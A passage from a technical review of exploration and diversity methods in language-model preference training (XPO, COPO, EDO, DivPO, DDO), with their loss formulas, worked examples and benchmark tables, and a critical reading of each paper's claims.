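Xie and colleagues justify the term by optimism in the face of uncertainty, which means acting as if untested options were as good as the evidence allows. In the DPO derivation, a response's reward is its $\beta$-scaled log-ratio plus $\beta \log Z(x)$, which is the best penalised reward available on the prompt. If the rewards of familiar responses stay the same while their log-ratios fall, $\beta \log Z(x)$ must rise. The policy then behaves as though better responses exist, which leads to more reward if they do and informative labels if they don't.

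They prove that after $T$ rounds the best policy so far falls short of the KL-penalised optimum by an amount roughly proportional to $\sqrt{C/T}$, so halving the shortfall takes about four times as many comparisons. The proof assumes that:

- people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model;
- the network can represent the optimal policy, and no log-ratio exceeds a fixed bound;
- each round finds the true minimum of the loss, which is not convex and probably gets harder to minimise as $\beta$ shrinks.

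The bound is useful only if $C$, the coverability coefficient, is small. $C$ is the smallest number for which one fixed distribution gives every response at least $1/C$ of the probability that any policy in the class could give it. With 50 possible responses, $C$ is at most 50. For text, the upper limit is the vocabulary size raised to the response length, although the true value may be far smaller. The paper is purely theoretical, so it gives no value of $C$ for a real language model.

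The guarantee also concerns search, not variety, because XPO aims at the same concentrated optimum as DPO.

The standard version keeps every comparison, but its exploration term depends only on samples from the reference policy. In a variant, the second response comes from a randomly chosen earlier policy, and the exploration term lowers the likelihood of responses the run has already produced. The theory also covers this variant, which is closer to historical exploration.

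### COPO estimates counts with coin flips

COPO rewards rarity directly. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-Based Exploration*, add a bonus to online DPO that is roughly

$$\alpha \, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,y)}}\right],$$

where $N(x,y)$ is the number of times the prompt and response have appeared together. Song and colleagues used the same square root for final answers in mathematics. For chat, COPO has to estimate the counts, which it does with a small network:

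1. Each time a prompt-response pair appears in the data, flip 20 coins and record each result as +1 or −1.
2. Train the network to predict the flips from the language model's last hidden state for that pair.
3. Square the network's 20 outputs and average them. The result estimates $1/N$.

If a pair has appeared once, the network can learn its flips exactly, so the average square of its predictions is 1. If the pair has appeared four times, with new flips each time, the best prediction for each coin is the mean of four results, whose square averages 1/4. The bonus is then half as large. Similar pairs have similar hidden states, so a paraphrase should count as a partial repeat.

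Bai and colleagues also prove that regret grows no faster than about $\sqrt{T}$ if the reward is a linear function of known features. The link to counts is exact only when every prompt-response pair has its own feature, in which case the features can't represent similarity between pairs.

They trained two models, Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for three iterations on UltraFeedback. In each iteration, the model wrote one response per prompt. A small reward model ranked it against the two responses in the dataset, and the best and worst of the three became the training pair. The table shows scores after each iteration on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses an automatic judge to compare answers with reference answers and adjusts for length. SELM is an exploration method that doesn't use counts.

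| Method | Zephyr | Llama | Llama, 20% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 20.5 / 22.1 / 22.2 | 30.9 / 33.9 / 33.2 | 26.6 / 28.0 / 28.2 |
| SELM | 20.5 / 21.8 / 24.3 | 31.1 / 33.5 / 34.7 | 27.8 / 28.8 / 29.3 |
| COPO | 26.4 / 27.2 / 26.9 | 33.7 / 34.3 / 35.5 | 28.3 / 30.1 / 31.8 |

COPO finished ahead in all three settings. But if a growing record of past responses caused the gains, its lead over online DPO should grow with each iteration. On Zephyr, the lead shrank from 5.9 points to 4.7. It grew steadily only in the test with less data, from 1.7 to 3.6 points, which is the best sign that exploration helped.

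Some of the early lead may also come from COPO training a small set of added weights (a technique called LoRA) while the baselines updated the whole model. With a bonus a tenth as strong, COPO on Llama still scored 32.9 after one iteration, two points above online DPO. By the third iteration it reached 33.8, compared with 35.5 at the normal strength, so the bonus itself may add about two points on Llama.

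The record also contained less history than the formula implies. Each iteration used a different portion of the prompts, so the same prompt-response pair could hardly ever appear twice, and any higher count had to come from similarity between different prompts. The network trained on responses from the latest policy, so it could retain information about earlier responses only through weights carried over between iterations.

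The policy also generated its responses at temperature 0, always taking the most likely next token. If training applies the bonus to these stored responses, as the paper's description suggests, it raises the likelihood of each one by an amount that depends on its rarity, without comparing rare and common responses to the same prompt. This could even concentrate more probability on the answer the model already gives.

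The main experiments measured win rates and benchmark scores, so they can't show whether users would get more varied answers. On Zephyr, responses became longer in the last iteration, and the length-adjusted score fell slightly. Bai and colleagues suspect that the bonus encourages long responses because these can look new.

### EDO rewards departure from the previous policy

Exploration-Driven Optimization (EDO) applies a term like XPO's to repeated rounds of training. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning*, use it with both iterative DPO and GRPO. If $\pi_{t-1}$ is the policy from the previous iteration, the DPO version minimises

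$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \alpha\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{t-1}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The added part equals $-\alpha\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t-1} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, so the loss falls as the new policy moves away from the old one.

Li and colleagues expect this to flatten the distribution, but a policy can also move away from the old one by becoming narrower. If the old policy splits its probability evenly between two answers and the new one splits it 98 to 2, the divergence is 1.27. The opposite change gives a divergence of only 0.60. The exact term therefore rewards concentrating on one answer more than returning to an even split. XPO's term has the same property relative to the reference policy. EDO's memory is also very short, so a policy that alternated between two answers would earn the bonus every time.

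Training estimates the average from a limited number of samples. When it lowers the likelihood of a few long responses, an enormous number of unsampled ones could gain probability, which may spread probability more than the formula implies.

The experiments used mathematics and science questions. The training pairs came from comparing answers with known solutions, not from human preferences. The table compares the DPO version with ETO, a form of iterative DPO without the exploration term. Each cell shows accuracy with one answer, then with a majority vote over ten answers. The s1K dataset contains very hard questions.

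| Method | s1K, Qwen | s1K, Llama | MATH, Qwen | GSM8K, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | 37.0 / 47.3 | 17.7 / 26.7 | 73.2 / 77.4 | 81.5 / 89.2 |
| EDO with DPO | 36.9 / 48.9 | 18.7 / 28.6 | 73.0 / 78.6 | 81.5 / 88.9 |

Li and colleagues say that EDO consistently beat ETO, but the two performed about equally when the model gave a single answer. With voting, EDO was 1.2 to 1.9 points better in three settings and slightly worse in the fourth. We would expect this pattern if EDO's answers were a little more varied, since voting works better when errors differ.

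The direct measurements also show a small gain. Over three training runs, the share of distinct four-token sequences rose from 0.362 to 0.370 on MATH and from 0.486 to 0.515 on GSM8K. The GRPO version raised this share from 0.20 to 0.40 on MATH, but plain GRPO started much lower than ETO. Paraphrases and wrong answers can also raise this share, so it doesn't measure how many correct methods remained. In one geometry example, the model trained without the term gave three near-identical wrong solutions, while the EDO model tried three approaches and one reached the right answer.

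More exploration eventually reduces accuracy. On MATH, raising $\alpha$ from 0.001 to 0.1 increased the four-token score from 0.369 to 0.380, but accuracy when a reward model picked the best of ten answers fell from 78.5 to 76.9 per cent, below the 77.5 per cent without the term.

### DivPO changes which responses form a pair

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivPO, which changes how training pairs are chosen but not the loss. The policy generates a pool of responses to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. Responses within a threshold of $\rho$ per cent of the score range from the top score are candidates for the chosen response, and those equally close to the bottom score are candidates for the rejected one. DivPO chooses the most unusual candidate from the top group and rejects the most ordinary one from the bottom group.

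Suppose a pool contains five responses, with these invented scores:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Log-likelihood | −12 | −21 | −25 | −10 | −19 |

Standard DPO would train the model to prefer the best response, A, over the worst, E. The scores span 0.08, so with $\rho = 30$ the top group contains the responses scoring above 0.156 (A and B) and the bottom group those below 0.124 (D and E). DivPO trains the model to prefer B over D, because B is much less likely than A and D is much more likely than E. C is the rarest response, but its score is too low for the top group.

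This choice may also reduce squeezing, because the rejected response is one that the policy often gives.

Lanchantin and colleagues first asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent people, each with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation in a fixed format. A program checked the format, and every valid answer earned the same reward. They sampled 10,000 answers from each model. The last column shows their diversity score, averaged over the three attributes, multiplied by the number of valid answers.

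| Training | Valid answers | Distinct values per valid answer | Distinct values in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 24% | about 1,100 |
| DPO | 99% | 20% | about 2,000 |
| Online DPO | 100% | 9% | about 850 |
| DivPO, by word frequency | 99% | 45% | about 4,400 |
| Online DivPO, by word frequency | 100% | 54% | about 5,400 |

Offline DPO nearly doubled the number of distinct values because many more of its answers were valid, although it looks slightly harmful by the paper's measure. Online DPO, however, lost variety. The target can't explain this loss because the optimal policy preserves the reference model's ratios among equally good answers, so the training process must have narrowed the policy. Sampling from the current model seems to have made this worse. Fresh samples had the opposite effect with DivPO, perhaps because its rule stops selecting a name once the policy produces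 it often.

The second task is a better test of preference training because its rewards came from a reward model. The policy had to list five words for a story with a given title. Lanchantin and colleagues sampled 16 lists per title and counted the different words, out of a possible 80. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the reward model scored the trained model's list higher than the original model's. In the DivPO rows, likelihood determines which lists count as unusual.

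| Training | Different words | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8 | – |
| DPO | 31.1 | 84% |
| DivPO, ρ = 10 | 34.3 | 84% |
| DivPO, ρ = 20 | 44.4 | 76% |
| DivPO, ρ = 30 | 54.3 | 68% |
| DivPO, ρ = 50 | 72.1 | 40% |

The 74.6 per cent increase in story diversity, from 31.1 to 54.3 words, came with a 16-point drop in win rate, although the abstract reports similar win rates. At equal quality, the gain over DPO was about 10 per cent. Still, the model with $\rho = 30$ was both more varied than the original and usually better, which DPO didn't achieve. The same reward model picked the training pairs and evaluated the results, so independent readers might see the trade-off differently.

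The outputs are also lists of words rather than stories. For the title "The Eyes of the World", DPO used "witness" in 11 of 16 lists, while DivPO's choices included "perspicacious" and "ennui". When the original model wrote a paragraph from each list, the stories based on DivPO's lists with $\rho = 30$ contained 15 per cent more distinct words than those based on DPO's, at slightly lower quality. None of the measures compares plots or meanings, so a user might get a richer vocabulary without many more ideas.

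### Direct Diversity Optimization keeps several successful branches

DivPO's loss still has one winner per pair, so it doesn't specify how probable two good responses should be relative to each other. Direct Diversity Optimization (DDO) specifies this relative probability. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, designed DDO for agents that act in several steps, such as a model that shops online.

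They start from a successful run, return to an intermediate point and ask a larger model for different actions. The larger model continues from each action to the end, and the environment reports success or failure. This gives a set of branches from the same situation. Among the successful ones, let $q_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the reference policy's probabilities, rescaled to sum to one. The target is a flatter version:

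$$q(j) \propto q_{\mathrm{ref}}(j)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = 0.5.$$

For two successful branches $u$ and $v$, the target margin is

$$m^* = \log \frac{q(u)}{q(v)} - \log \frac{q_{\mathrm{ref}}(u)}{q_{\mathrm{ref}}(v)}.$$

With $m$ as the usual DPO margin and $p^* = \sigma(\beta m^*)$, the loss for the pair is

$$-p^* \log \sigma(\beta m) - (1 - p^*) \log\big(1 - \sigma(\beta m)\big).$$

Suppose a shopping agent can find a charger by searching for a brand or by filtering on price, and both routes succeed. The reference policy chooses them with probabilities 0.80 and 0.05, a ratio of 16 to 1, and the square root of that ratio gives a target of 4 to 1. The target margin is log(4/16) = −1.39, so with $\beta = 0.5$ the training label $p^*$ is 1/3. At the start, $m = 0$ and the model's value is 1/2, so the update shifts probability towards the price filter. If other updates later push the ratio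 to 49 to 1, this loss pulls it back, whereas the ordinary DPO loss with a fixed winner would keep increasing the margin. DDO uses the ordinary DPO loss for pairs of a success and a failure.

Ko and colleagues tested a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on two grid-world benchmarks and WebShop, a simulated online shop. To measure useful variety, they grouped successful runs that used essentially the same strategy and divided the number of groups by the number of attempts. All the methods in the table used the same branches, and the sampling temperature was 0.6 except in the last row.

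| Method | Success rate | Distinct successful strategies per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model before preference training | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| DPO | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| DivPO, adapted to branches | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| DDO | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| DPO at temperature 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.39 |

DDO was best on both measures. Dividing the second column by the first gives roughly 0.55 strategies per success for the supervised model, 0.46 for DPO and 0.53 for DDO. DDO therefore seems to have preserved variety among successful runs while making success more common. Raising DPO's temperature produced almost as many strategies as DDO with only a small drop in success rate, so DDO's clearest advantage over this simpler option is its higher success rate.

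Keeping alternatives also helped DDO recover from disruptions. When Ko and colleagues replaced one action in a successful grid-world run, DDO still finished the task 75.2 per cent of the time, compared with 69.7 per cent for DPO.

The method needs an environment that can return to an earlier state, a strong model to propose alternatives, and a clear signal of success. One could adapt the loss to chat by treating every response above a reward threshold as a success, but the reward model would then determine which differences between responses are kept.

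### Memory, search and variety compared

The methods differ in what they keep from earlier in training and in whether they aim to improve exploration during training or the diversity of the final model's outputs.

| Method | What it keeps | Main aim | Effect on variety | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | All comparisons and reference samples | Search | Untested | Untested |
| COPO | Estimated counts of similar pairs | Search | Not measured in the main experiments | Higher win rates, some longer answers |
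| EDO with DPO | Samples from the previous policy | Both | 2 to 6% more distinct four-token sequences | Little change with one answer, usually a small gain with voting |
| DivPO | Only the current pool | Variety | 10% more distinct words than DPO at ρ = 10, 75% more at ρ = 30 | No loss at ρ = 10, 16 points lower win rate at ρ = 30 |
| DDO | A fixed set of branches | Variety | 0.40 strategies per attempt, against 0.31 for DPO | Success 8 points higher than DPO |

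The figures come from different tasks and measures, so we can't use them to rank the methods. For example, the adapted version of DivPO hardly improved on DPO in Ko and colleagues' tests, although DivPO had large effects on names and word lists. DivPO's rule needs several acceptable responses that differ in rarity, and a handful of branches may not provide them.

Testing what a memory of earlier responses adds would be fairly easy. DivPO can use any measure of rarity, so a developer could replace the policy's current likelihoods with COPO's estimated counts, collected over the whole run and repeated visits to the same prompts. The loss and the reward threshold would stay the same, so any difference in the results would come from the measure of rarity. A third version, with counts from only the current pool, would separate the effect of remembering earlier responses from the effect of counting.
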